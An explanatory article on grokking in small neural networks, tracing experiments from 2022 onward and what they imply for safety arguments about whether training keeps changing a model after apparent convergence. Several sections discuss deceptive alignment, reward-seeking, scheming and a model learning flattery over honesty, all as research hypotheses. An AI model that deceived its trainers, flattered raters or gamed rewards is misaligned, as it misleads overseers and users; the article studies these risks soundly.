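# Grokking as evidence in the debate over how far gradient descent searches

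## What grokking is and why it matters to arguments about training

Grokking is when a neural network begins to succeed on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, first described it in *Grokking* (2022), in small networks they had trained on arithmetic. They discovered it by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, a team member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run that seemed to have plateaued, and the network meanwhile became accurate on questions it had never seen. The name comes from "grok", a word the novelist Robert A. Heinlein coined for understanding something so thoroughly that the observer merges with it.

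Grokking matters outside machine-learning theory because it is evidence about what further training does to a network that already seems fully trained. Since 2022, writers on AI safety have drawn opposing conclusions from it. Some cite it as a sign that training settles on simple, general solutions of the kind designers want. Others think it suggests that training keeps replacing solutions after it seems to be over, so good behaviour observed early may not last.

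### Fitting, memorising and generalising

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. The loss measures how far the network is from assigning probability 1 to the right answer. Most commonly, the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the right answer. This loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.05 when p is 0.95, and zero only when p is 1. Gradient descent trains the network by calculating which direction to change each weight to lower the loss on the training examples, moving all the weights a small step that way, and repeating.

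Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss. It is the share of examples on which the model gives the right answer the highest probability. It can reach 100% while the loss is still above zero, and the weights then keep changing, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. Apparent convergence is the point at which training accuracy has levelled off and training looks finished, whether or not the weights have stopped changing.

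Researchers check whether a network has learned more than its training examples by holding some examples back and measuring the loss and accuracy on those too. Modular addition is a small example, and it works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. On a clock with five numbers, all the sums fit in a table of 25 cells. In this table, a network would train on the 15 cells that show a number and be tested on the ten that show question marks.

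| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | ? |
| 1 | 1 | ? | 3 | ? | 0 |
| 2 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| 4 | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

One way to get the 15 visible cells right is to store them one by one. This is a memorising solution, and it is useless for the question marks. Another way is to add the two numbers and subtract five if the sum is five or more, which fills in all 25 cells. This is a general solution, meaning a rule that fits the training examples and also works on unseen examples from the same source. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) express the difference using two losses, l_t over the training set and l_g over every possible input, and compare a network f with the correct function f\*. Both kinds of solution have l_t(f) ≈ l_t(f\*), but l_g(f) ≫ l_g(f\*) for a memorising solution and l_g(f) ≈ l_g(f\*)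 for a general one.

The training loss does not distinguish between the two, so something else must determine which one a network learns. One factor may be regularisation, which is any pressure toward simpler solutions that the designers add to training. The most studied form is weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights. In its textbook version, training minimises the training loss plus λ times the sum of the squared weights, so a larger λ pulls the weights more strongly toward zero. Even without regularisation, training may have a simplicity bias, a tendency to find simpler solutions among those that fit the data, though researchers dispute which measure of simplicity applies.

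### The 2022 experiments

Power and colleagues used larger tables like the one above and tried about a dozen operations. Most were arithmetic modulo 97 (addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials), and the others combined permutations of five objects, which form the group S5. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights. It received each number as a separate symbol with no internal structure, so 41 was no more like 42 than like 7, and the network had to learn anything it represented about the numbers from the equations.

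In their best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97 and the network trained on half of the table, about 4,650 equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level. The loss on that unseen half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. Anyone following the standard advice to stop when test loss starts climbing would have ended the run long before the network generalized.

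The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network sees. For S5, when the training share was around 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts multiply the time by between five and eight. With much larger shares, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together, so there was little delay. On some operations, the networks did not generalise within the training budget. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they learned nothing beyond their training examples, even with 95% of the table to train on.

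Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, later measured these effects across 384 combinations of settings, using a simpler network on modular addition and division. Doubling the training data cut the time to generalise by a factor of about four, while doubling the width of the network cut it by a factor of only about 1.2. The effect of data is much weaker here than in the 2022 figures. By Kataria's formula, going from 25% to 30% of the table would save less than a third of the time, whereas the S5 runs saved 80% or more. This is probably because Kataria's sweep started at 30% of the table and averaged over everything up to 97%, while the S5 measurement was taken close to the smallest training set that worked. The tasks and networks also differed.

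Weight decay had the largest effect of the training changes Power and colleagues tried on S5, more than halving the data the network needed compared with most of the others. But their well-known million-step run in 2022 generalised without it; they left it out deliberately to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Bertolotti and Cazzola found the later literature still split on whether weight decay is necessary or merely helpful. Some of that disagreement may come from how long the runs lasted. In Kataria's sweep, nearly all runs with a weight decay of 1 or more generalised, against fewer than 60% at 0.1, and Kataria conjectures that the memorising solution is stable below some critical strength. However, those runs stopped at 150,000 steps, and the 2022 run without weight decay would also have counted as a failure at that point.

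Increasing weight decay helps only up to a point. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained over a thousand tiny networks on a simple task with strings of 1s and 0s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised, and with somewhat more, they grokked. With still more, they generalised from the start, but with too much, they learned nothing.

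In the 2022 appendix, Power and colleagues report replacing some of the training answers with wrong ones. The networks still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, including the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to accuracy on unseen cells. So a network can hold a general rule and memorised exceptions at the same time, and finding a general solution does not by itself prove that the memorising one has gone.

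### Why the change looks sudden

Plots of grokking usually show test accuracy staying low and flat, then rising sharply. Such a curve suggests a phase change, a rapid improvement in one ability with slower change before and after. In the best-known plot, much of the apparent suddenness comes from the logarithmic horizontal axis, on which every tenfold increase in steps takes up the same width. On an axis from 1 to 1,000,000, the first 1,000 steps fill half the width and the last 900,000 fill only a sixth.

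In *Hypothesis*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Pope (2022) estimates from the curve that test accuracy starts to rise at about step 30,000 and levels off at about step 800,000. That climb lasts roughly three quarters of the run but takes up less than a quarter of the width of the printed logarithmic axis. Other runs are quicker, but "sudden" still overstates the change in many of them. In the typical case that Bertolotti and Cazzola plot on a linear axis, the network fits its training set within 1,000 passes through the data, and test accuracy climbs between passes 4,000 and 8,000. This matters for safety arguments because repeated testing could catch a change spread over most of a run, if the tests measure the right thing.

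### What happens after a solution is good enough

Grokking has become part of a dispute about training in general. The dispute is over whether training in effect stops once a network has apparently converged on the first adequate solution, or continues until it finds one that scores better. The better-scoring one could be a loophole solution, meaning behaviour that scores well on the training objective in a way the designers did not want.

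The mechanics alone give some support to each answer. As the training loss approaches zero, gradient descent changes the weights less and less, which favours whatever solution is already in place. But the loss seldom reaches zero exactly, and weight decay keeps changing the weights regardless, so over enough steps a solution with a small advantage could replace it.

Much of the argument concerns path dependence, the degree to which the final model depends on what it learned early and on details of the training run. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) describe the two extremes in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. When path dependence is high, the circuits a network forms early (parts of the network that carry out identifiable computations) survive to the end, so inspecting the model halfway through training gives a good idea of the final model. When it is low, later circuits replace earlier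 ones, and separate runs produce similar models whatever happened along the way. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about which description fits real systems, and they thought the several properties they had grouped under the term were probably correlated.

A late change does not necessarily mean that training was searching for a better solution, though. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) mathematically analyzes a very simple classifier. One of its inputs predicts the right answer perfectly but is faint, and hundreds of others are pure noise. The noise inputs happen to correlate with the answers in the training set, so the classifier quickly fits its training examples by relying on them. They cannot remove all of the training loss, and the remaining loss slowly increases the weight on the faint input until test accuracy rises. This process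 starts at the first training step, but its effect on test accuracy takes a long time to appear. It does not require weight decay, and too much weight decay keeps the classifier from ever reaching the target accuracy.

The same analysis includes a case in which training gets stuck. If the noise inputs outnumber the training examples, the model can use them to fit the examples exactly, and in the limit of a faint signal and slight weight decay, test accuracy stays at chance. A toy model that can produce both outcomes doesn't show what large networks do, but it suggests that the question of whether training stops at the first adequate solution may have no single answer, and that the outcome depends a good deal on how much loss the first solution leaves.

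### Two inferences from grokking

The hopeful use of grokking, set out in full, needs five steps.

- H1. In grokking, a network that already fits its training examples with a memorising solution moves on to a general solution.
- H2. It does so because gradient descent favours general solutions over memorising ones.
- H3. The same preference operates in large networks trained on realistic tasks.
- H4. In those tasks the general solution is the intended solution, the behaviour the designers want, including in situations the training data do not settle.
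- H5. Therefore further training tends to bring a network closer to what its designers want.

The worried use starts from the same curves.

- W1. In grokking, a network changes how it produces its answers long after apparent convergence.
- W2. It does so because training carries on toward whichever solution scores best overall, regularisation and simplicity bias included, whatever the network learned first.
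- W3. The same holds for large networks trained on realistic tasks.
- W4. In those tasks some unintended solution scores at least as well as the intended one.
- W5. Therefore good behaviour at apparent convergence gives little assurance about the final model.

Pope is the main source for H2, but the post stops well short of H5. It suggests that a tendency to favour general patterns in AI systems could be helpful or dangerous. W2 draws mostly on Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which presents grokking as evidence for low path dependence. The unintended solution that most concerns Hubinger is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves its other goals. The talk claims that the network in grokking always ends up with the exact algorithm. That is too strong, because in the 2022 experiments networks never generalised on some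 operations within the training budget.

A reader could accept the first three steps of both arguments without contradiction. H2 and W2 are compatible because, if general solutions are simpler, a process that ends at the best overall score will often end at a general one. H3 and W3 both depend largely on whether anything like grokking occurs outside toy tasks. The two arguments disagree at the fourth step, about what the favoured solution is.

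### General and intended solutions

Hubinger gives an example of the gap. Suppose a network is trained to sort pictures into two classes, where everything in the first class is blue and has one shape, and everything in the second is red and has another. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape would both fit the training pictures perfectly and work on any number of new pictures from the same source, so both are general solutions. They disagree only when someone swaps the colours, and then, by Hubinger's account, the network consistently goes by colour. If the designers intended it to go by shape, it has learned a general solution other than the intended one, and no amount of testing on pictures from the original source would have revealed this.

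A loophole solution can be general in this way. The same talk mentions an agent that trained in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, and learned to run right instead of learning to fetch the coin. Running right worked on every new level of that kind. The pressure that removes memorising solutions in grokking, whatever it is, would not obviously remove this habit, because the habit needs no list of special cases and may well be simpler than the behaviour the designers intended.

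In modular arithmetic, a fully general solution cannot differ from the intended one. The table is finite, and the network has no symbols for anything outside it. The designers want every cell filled in correctly, and the test consists of cells from the same table, marked by the same rule. A network that gets every cell right therefore does all they could ask, whatever internal method it uses. Bertolotti and Cazzola build this into their formal definition by measuring generalisation against the correct function over all possible inputs. H4 is true of these experiments by construction, and W4 is false of them for the same reason, if it means a solution that gets the whole table right and is still unwanted.

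## Early 2022: grokking read as a preference for general solutions

The case for H2, that gradient descent favours general solutions over memorising ones, dates from February 2022, when Pope proposed an explanation of grokking. Pope was trying to explain why a network that already gets its training examples right goes on to learn anything else. Pope thought the explanation was probably true but had run no experiments to confirm it.

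### Why a circuit that serves many examples might win

Pope answers that every training example pushes the network toward circuits that do well on that example. Circuits that help with more examples therefore get more of these pushes. Circuits that cover few examples, which Pope calls shallow, are easier to form, so they appear first. But training maintains them less strongly, and more general circuits eventually overtake them.

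Forgetting adds to the effect. Networks usually train on a small random batch of examples at each step (stochastic gradient descent), and a step that helps with one batch can damage what the network learned from others. In the best-known grokking run, only training on a particular equation would repair a circuit that stored just that equation, while steps taken for the thousands of others could degrade it. A circuit that served a thousand equations would be repaired far more often. Pope suggested that weight decay and random noise speed up generalisation for the same reason, because they degrade shallow circuits and let general ones replace them.

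The post illustrates this with a network that has to memorise two input–output pairs. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that detect particular symbols in the input and pass on information about them. The network could use two heads, one for each pair, or a single head that detects either pair and produces the matching answer. Pope expected training to favour the single head, because both examples reinforce it. But the single head is still only memorising, and would probably fail on anything unseen. In this argument, a more "general" circuit is one that gets more of the training examples right, whether or not it works on new ones.

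Pope supposed that circuits keep merging until they form a real rule. In multiplication modulo 97, a circuit that did ordinary multiplication would be right whenever the product is below 97, as with 8 × 9 = 72. Another could subtract 97 from products between 97 and 193, so that 10 × 12 gives 23. Each of these simple circuits handles many training examples and also gets some unseen ones right. On this account, a network midway through grokking holds many such partial rules, which later combine into one. Pope read the sudden spikes in published loss curves as moments when one general circuit replaced several shallow ones, but was unsure why a replacement should make the loss jump.

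*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) had already argued for the core idea that similar examples push the weights in similar directions, so the pushes add up and training favours changes that help many examples at once. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) works through a case small enough to check by hand. A model predicts a number by multiplying each of six inputs by a weight and adding up the results. Each of the four training examples has a private input, which no other example uses, and an input that all four share. The weights start at zero, and every step changes the shared weight four times as much as each private weight. By the time the model fits the training set, the shared weight is 0.8 and each private weight is 0.2. On a fifth example, where the right answer is −1, the model predicts −0.8. Without the shared input, it would fit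 the four training examples just as well but predict 0 on the fifth.

This example supports a preference for shared patterns, but it doesn't reproduce grokking. The shared weight is larger than the private weights from the first step, whereas in grokking the memorising solution comes first. Once the errors reach zero, the weights stop changing, and a fifth of each training answer still comes from a private weight. A little weight decay would not change this, because a shared weight of 0.8 and private weights of 0.2 already give the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

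The mechanism may also not operate late in training, when it would be needed to explain grokking. With the usual loss, the push from an example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the right answer, so examples it has nearly mastered hardly push at all. Chatterjee and Zielinski concluded that the few examples not yet fitted come to dominate, which leads to overfitting, and saw this as a reason to stop training early. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) goes further and argues that the intuition about helping many examples holds only at the very beginning, while the model still gets most examples wrong.

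Pope's hypothesis may still hold in modular arithmetic. If the network is about equally confident on every equation, the pushes from all the equations shrink together, and a circuit that serves a thousand equations still gets about a thousand times the push of a circuit that serves one. Such even confidence is much less likely in a realistic dataset with a minority of hard or mislabelled examples.

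### Shah's rival account

Pope quotes a different guess that Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had made in an earlier summary of the grokking paper. Shah reasoned that a function that stores every training answer with full confidence is very complicated, so the network learns an imperfect version that gives the right answer a probability of, say, 0.95. The true rule is much simpler and can easily reach 0.99. In his account, training finds the memorising function quickly and then moves mostly at random. Once it reaches the true rule, or something close enough, the network rapidly becomes confident and then barely changes.

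Beren Millidge's January blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022) describes a network with so many spare weights that the settings with zero training loss form one connected region. In this account, training brings the network to some point in the region, and noise from random batches then moves it around until it reaches a part that generalises. Millidge acknowledged in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) that this doesn't explain why networks that have grokked rarely lose the ability to generalise, since a random walk should leave that part as easily as it entered.

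Millidge's proposed repair is that noise throws the weights around more where the loss rises steeply on either side, so they drift toward flatter areas and stay there. Flat areas also take up much more of the space, and Millidge expected them to generalise better. With that addition, the account gives training a preferred destination, as H2 does, but for reasons that have nothing to do with how many examples a circuit serves. (By then, an August 2022 study of a grokking network had ruled out a purely random walk, because its general circuit grew smoothly well before test accuracy rose.)

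Pope raised several objections to Shah's version. Memorising is not complicated, since a network only needs to detect each input and look up the stored answer. Complex machinery more plausibly develops step by step, as it does in biological evolution, than all at once. The long climb in test accuracy is also hard to explain if the network finds the rule and switches quickly. In a replication that recorded the losses, test loss began to fall at around step 13,000, while the lowest values of the training loss stayed flat or rose until about step 23,000.

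Shah granted in the comments that the last point was important and that the random-search story had not predicted it. It is also a problem for Pope's account, because if training examples were strengthening the general circuit by pushing the training loss down, the loss should have fallen as that circuit grew. Pope's account works only if something else, such as weight decay or noise, was removing the shallow circuits at about the same rate.

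Shah also answered the other objections. He argued that each stored answer could well stall at 0.95 because only one example reinforces it, an argument that in effect uses Pope's own mechanism. He also argued that a long climb does not rule out a simple switch, because the gradients after memorisation are tiny and nothing can change fast.

Shah also thought that most neural networks, including language models, probably learn through the gradual merging Pope described, and that this explains why their loss curves are smooth. Grokking would then be an exception that occurs in abstract arithmetic because there may be only two solutions there, the lookup table and the true rule, with no useful partial solutions between them. If that is right, grokking would be poor evidence for H2, though H2 could still be true of large models.

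### Raising the learning rate

As a test, Shah suggested multiplying the learning rate by 100 once grokking had clearly begun. The learning rate sets how far the weights move for a gradient of a given size, so if tiny gradients were all that slowed the switch, the rest of it should then be about 100 times faster. Shah thought Pope's account did not predict this speedup, because that account requires many successive rounds of merging.

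Tom Lieberum tried the quick version on modular addition by raising the learning rate. A hundredfold increase ruined the network's accuracy, but fivefold and tenfold increases worked. Lieberum counted grokking as starting at step 300. From there it took about 1,700 steps at the normal learning rate and about 150 steps at ten times that rate. Shah called this relatively strong evidence for the random-search view.

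Pope then ran a version that kept the learning rate at 0.001 for 1,000 steps before raising it. The network generalised sooner than usual at 50 times the original rate, but never did at ten times. In both runs, training accuracy collapsed to the level of test accuracy as soon as the rate went up, and the two then rose together, at least for a while. Pope took this to mean that the higher rate had moved training into a different mode, in which the network learns general patterns straight away instead of memorising first. Shah noted that even training accuracy took 1,000 to 2,000 steps to recover, whereas the original memorising had taken about 400, and said the result counted against the random-search story.

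Lieberum's first result also looked weaker on inspection. The network reached 100% training accuracy only at step 500, so Lieberum had raised the learning rate before it finished memorising. By then it was getting nearly half of the unseen sums right, which Shah attributed to a shortcut. A network that has learned only that x + y equals y + x can answer any unseen sum whose reverse is in the training set. Shah suggested trying harder operations where order matters. On the permutation group S5, Lieberum found that raising the rate partway through never worked. On modular division, small increases helped, but a fivefold increase at the start of grokking destroyed the network's progress. The same fivefold rate worked very well when used from the first step.

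By the end, Shah accepted that one cannot just multiply the learning rate by ten once grokking starts. This counts against the prediction but gives little support to Pope's account, and Pope had said early on that a speed-up wouldn't favour either account. Raising the rate was too crude an intervention. It was meant to speed up a process already under way, but it often destroyed the memorising solution, so the network did its later learning from a different starting point. The runs were also informal and used different settings, and nobody looked at what the circuits were doing.

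Pope had proposed more direct tests. One was to measure how much each neuron contributes to each answer and see whether a few neurons become important for many answers as training goes on. Another was to delete the most important neurons at successive stages and see whether the damage grows. Pope conceded that even supportive results would show only that general circuits replace shallow ones, not that they do so because they serve more examples. The post also describes earlier experiments that suggest another possible cause. Researchers drew networks at random until one fit the training data, and that network also tended to generalise, without gradient descent. Pope thought both effects could be real.

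### From covering many examples to doing what designers want

Pope suggests at the end of the post that capable AI systems may learn a general habit of looking for wide-ranging explanations, which Pope calls mesa-generalisation. Humans seem to have this habit, since they create religions, ideologies and conspiracy theories that explain much of the world with one idea. Philosophers have used it to look for a universal theory of ethics, and perhaps designers could direct an AI system towards the same goal. But nobody knows which form the habit would take, and it could affect behaviour in ways that are hard to predict from the training data.

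In the post, Pope also warned that early results might look encouraging, because a system of about human ability should favour concepts that are useful in many situations, and people would often use these concepts too. A more capable system could form concepts that apply even more widely and that people do not share, and the early good behaviour could then collapse. Pope was therefore already close to W5 while arguing for H2, and he later decided that grokking was much less important than he had assumed in this post.

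Before the hypothesis could support the idea that training finds what designers intend, it would have to link covering training examples to success on new ones. A lookup table of the whole training set covers as many training examples as the true rule does. Pope answers that circuits keep merging until the only way to fit more correct answers into one circuit is to model whatever produced the data. That assumes something limits how much a circuit can store. The number of examples covered doesn't set such a limit, though weight decay might.

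The behaviour designers want would also have to be the one that fits the most training examples. Sometimes another behaviour fits just as many, as with the agent that learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, and sometimes another fits more. Suppose human raters score a model's answers and prefer a pleasant falsehood to the truth in 3% of cases. Honesty then fits 97% of the training examples, while telling raters what they want to hear fits all of them, so a process that favours the behaviour with the best fit would favour flattery.

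Later writing on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well, applies the same reasoning to bad habits. *Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, models a choice between learning skills specific to each task and reasoning about how to get reward, which is useful in every task. In its simulations, adding more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant. This result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic is also useful almost everywhere and is not reward-seeking, so usefulness across many tasks does not by itself distinguish bad habits from good ones.

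Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes nearly the same argument as Pope to explain why training might favour models that pursue whatever gets them selected, or that do so as part of a longer-term scheme. A single goal that applies in every situation is reinforced in all of them. The paper adds that scheming needs extra reasoning that training may never use and that could therefore fade. By the same argument, training can favour the behaviour designers intend if they can make it the one rewarded most widely. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI built a training set around that possibility, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields, to study whether those traits carry over to situations outside training.

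## August 2022: how a network moves from memorising to calculating

Pope and Shah had argued about what grokking does to a network's circuits, but neither had looked inside one. In August 2022, Neel Nanda, an independent researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, published an analysis of a network that had grokked modular addition. He worked out from its weights how it produced its answers, then traced that method back through training. In some of the early work, Tom Lieberum, who had run the first learning-rate tests, got a one-layer transformer to grok and noticed that much of its internal activity rose and fell in regular waves. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to more networks and refined the measurements.

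The network added numbers modulo 113. The addition table has 12,769 cells, and the network trained on 30% of them, about 3,830 sums. Each training step used all of these sums, so one step was one epoch, a complete pass through the training set. A weight decay of 1 shrank every weight by 0.1% per step at this learning rate. The network soon got all its training sums right, and its accuracy on the remaining cells rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

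### Addition by rotation

The method the network learned is like adding times on a clock, but with a hand that goes round many times. At frequency k, the hand makes a × k/113 full turns for the number a. Adding 113 to a number adds exactly k full turns, which bring the hand back to the same position. The hand points the same way for 150 as for 37, as addition modulo 113 requires.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, one of the five this network used, the number 100 turns the hand 12.389 times, so it stops at 0.389 of a turn, or 140.2°. The number 50 leaves it at 70.1°. The two angles add up to 210.3°, which is also where 37 leaves the hand.

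The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. These are −0.768 and 0.640 for 100, and 0.341 and 0.940 for 50. It combines them using two standard trigonometric identities, in which x and y are the two angles:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.768)(0.341) − (0.640)(0.940) ≈ −0.864

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (0.640)(0.341) + (−0.768)(0.940) ≈ −0.504

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score. A third identity turns the two results above into cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which peaks at 1 when c is correct. Here 37 scores 1 and 38 scores 0.712. But 45 scores 0.998, because it is eight places past 37 and 8 × 14 is 112, which takes the hand almost exactly once round.

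One frequency therefore barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The network widens the gap by adding the scores from several frequencies, which all peak at the right answer but mostly differ on the wrong ones.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
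| 45 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies count equally, no wrong answer totals more than 2.59. The network converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, so the size of the lead matters. With frequency 14 alone, the network would have to multiply its scores by about 4,500 to make 37 a thousand times as likely as its closest rival. With all five, a factor of about 3 is enough. Larger scores require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Pearce and colleagues found the same kind of solution in a simpler network that added modulo 67, and gave this as the reason that network used several frequencies.

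The difficult part for a network is multiplying cosines and sines together. A transformer mostly multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, which cannot produce the product of two inputs. This network approximated these products with its attention heads and its neurons, which replace negative values with zero. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity.

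A formula can fit a network's activity without describing how the network produces its answers, so the most convincing evidence comes from removing parts of the computation. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was leftover noise. When they instead removed the part of the neurons' activity that carried those frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Four more runs from different random starting weights arrived at the same method, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies. In that sense, only the frequencies depended on the path training took.

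The algorithm a network learned did depend on its design. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes small transformers that use a different algorithm for the same task, so even modular addition has more than one general solution. These transformers average the two numbers' positions on the circle, rather than multiplying them, and work out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) expresses the difference as an extra factor of |cos(πk(a − b)/113)| in the second algorithm's score at each frequency. If the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and that frequency contributes almost nothing.

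### Following the method back through training

Once Nanda knew what method the trained network used, he could measure how much the network relied on it earlier in training. His main measure was excluded loss. He wrote the network's scores as a sum of waves, deleted the waves at the frequencies the final network uses, and measured the loss on the training examples using what was left. Deleting a few waves should hardly affect a memorising solution, which is spread thinly over all of them, but a network that gets its answers by rotation should do much worse. The 2023 paper pairs this with restricted loss, which is measured using only the frequencies the final network uses.

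Memorising took the first 1,400 epochs. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was getting its training sums right without the frequencies it would later use. The weights grew considerably.

From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, training loss and test loss both stayed almost flat, but excluded loss rose steadily. This means more and more of the network's success on the training sums came from rotation. The weights shrank over the same period. By epoch 7,000, the weights that represent the input numbers were already concentrated on a few frequencies.

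The visible change, an improvement in test performance, came last. In Nanda's original account, the loss from the rotation method alone dropped sharply between epochs 8,000 and 12,000, and test loss followed slightly later, between 9,000 and 13,000, as the memorised part disappeared. The 2023 paper treats most of this as a single cleanup stage from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Test accuracy lagged because the memorised part was still adding what was in effect noise to the scores for unseen sums. With that noise deleted, the network could generalise before its ordinary test accuracy rose.

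This makes W1 more precise. The network did change its method after apparent convergence, but the change began almost as soon as it had finished memorising and affected test accuracy only later.

Such steady progress over 8,000 epochs also counts against the random walk that Millidge had proposed. The result is hard to explain with Millidge's repaired version too, because this network trained on every example at every step and so had none of the batch noise that both versions rely on. A drift toward flat areas might still matter in networks that train on small batches, but grokking can happen without it, and without the forgetting between batches that Pope had described.

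Pope correctly expected a gradual replacement, but unlike the partial rules he had sketched, each frequency contributes to every sum in the table. Shah was further off in guessing that nothing useful lies between the lookup table and the true rule, because the network combined the two for thousands of epochs without losing accuracy on the training set. This surprised Nanda as well.

### What weight decay does

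Nanda's explanation starts at the end of memorising, when two pressures come into balance. Larger weights reduce the loss by making the network more confident, while weight decay keeps shrinking them. Both pressures favour any change that gives the same confidence with a smaller total weight size. For example, a network that treats x + y and y + x as the same sum needs to store only half as many answers. Picking up regularities like this leads toward the general rule. Once the rotation circuit is good enough, keeping the memorised answers reduces the loss by less than it adds to the penalty on weight size, so weight decay removes them.

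In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) proved a version of this for the limit in which both the learning rate and weight decay are extremely small. After memorising, gradient descent in effect minimises the size of the weights while keeping the training loss at zero. In Pearce and colleagues' task with strings of 1s and 0s, the training loss rose slightly before the network generalised, because the weights were shrinking at the expense of some fit. That supports W2, since training was improving the combined score of loss and weight size even while the loss got worse.

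Pearce and colleagues also found settings where networks moved in the opposite direction. One small network without weight decay began to generalise and then switched to memorising, and others went from generalising to memorising and back again.

The size of the table affects which solution needs less weight. Storing more sums takes more weight, while the rotation method needs about the same amount however many there are. Nanda and colleagues tested this by changing the modulus while still training on 30% of the sums. The networks trained on sums modulo 53, about 840 of them, never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5. Those trained modulo 401, on about 48,000 sums, generalised immediately at every weight decay tried. Other researchers later developed this comparison into a theory of circuit efficiency.

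The network also grokked more slowly with less weight decay, taking about 60 times as long at 0.01 as at 1. This is roughly what one would expect if the slow step is the fading of unused weights, because a weight that nothing else acts on halves in about 700 steps at a weight decay of 1 and in about 70,000 at 0.01.

Nanda concluded from this that lower weight decay only delays grokking, and that any amount above zero would eventually be enough if the general circuit needs less weight. The evidence that any amount would be enough is weak. The networks that added modulo 53 did not generalise at a weight decay of 1 in the time they were trained, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that the wave structure forms only when weight decay passes a threshold, much as Kataria conjectured.

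Without weight decay, the network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, so the rotation circuit does not seem to have been forming slowly undetected. This appears to conflict with the million-step run in which Power and colleagues saw grokking without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that sudden spikes in the loss, which sometimes occur in such runs, have a regularising effect similar to that of weight decay.

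The kind of regularisation also matters. Nanda and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and all the networks grokked at two of the three rates they tested. They also tried a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes a network to use fewer of them, and none grokked. They speculate that rotation spreads the computation over many neurons, which dropout and ordinary weight decay encourage and the absolute-size penalty discourages. If so, H2 is too broad, because a pressure toward simplicity can favour or obstruct the general solution depending on the kind of simplicity it favours.

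Later work broadly supports this order of events. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also attributes grokking to competition between weight decay and loss reduction. It describes one memorising stage followed by two generalising stages, during which weight decay removes leftover noise and reduces the learned features to a few clean waves.

### Why circuits might appear suddenly

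Weight decay explains why a network would leave the memorising solution, but not why it reached that solution first. Nanda speculated that this is because a general circuit often has several parts that are useful only together. At first each part is so rough that improving another helps very little, so the gradients are weak. As one part improves, the others become more useful, all the gradients grow, and the circuit forms quickly. Memorising doesn't need this coordination, so it develops faster at first.

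His main example was the induction circuit, which lets a transformer continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. One attention head records which symbol came before each position. A second head uses that record to find the symbol that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and predicts that it will come next. If "Dursley" has already appeared, the circuit can complete the name after "D". In language models of up to 13 billion weights, induction circuits appear during a short period of training, and the models' ability to use earlier text improves abruptly at the same time.

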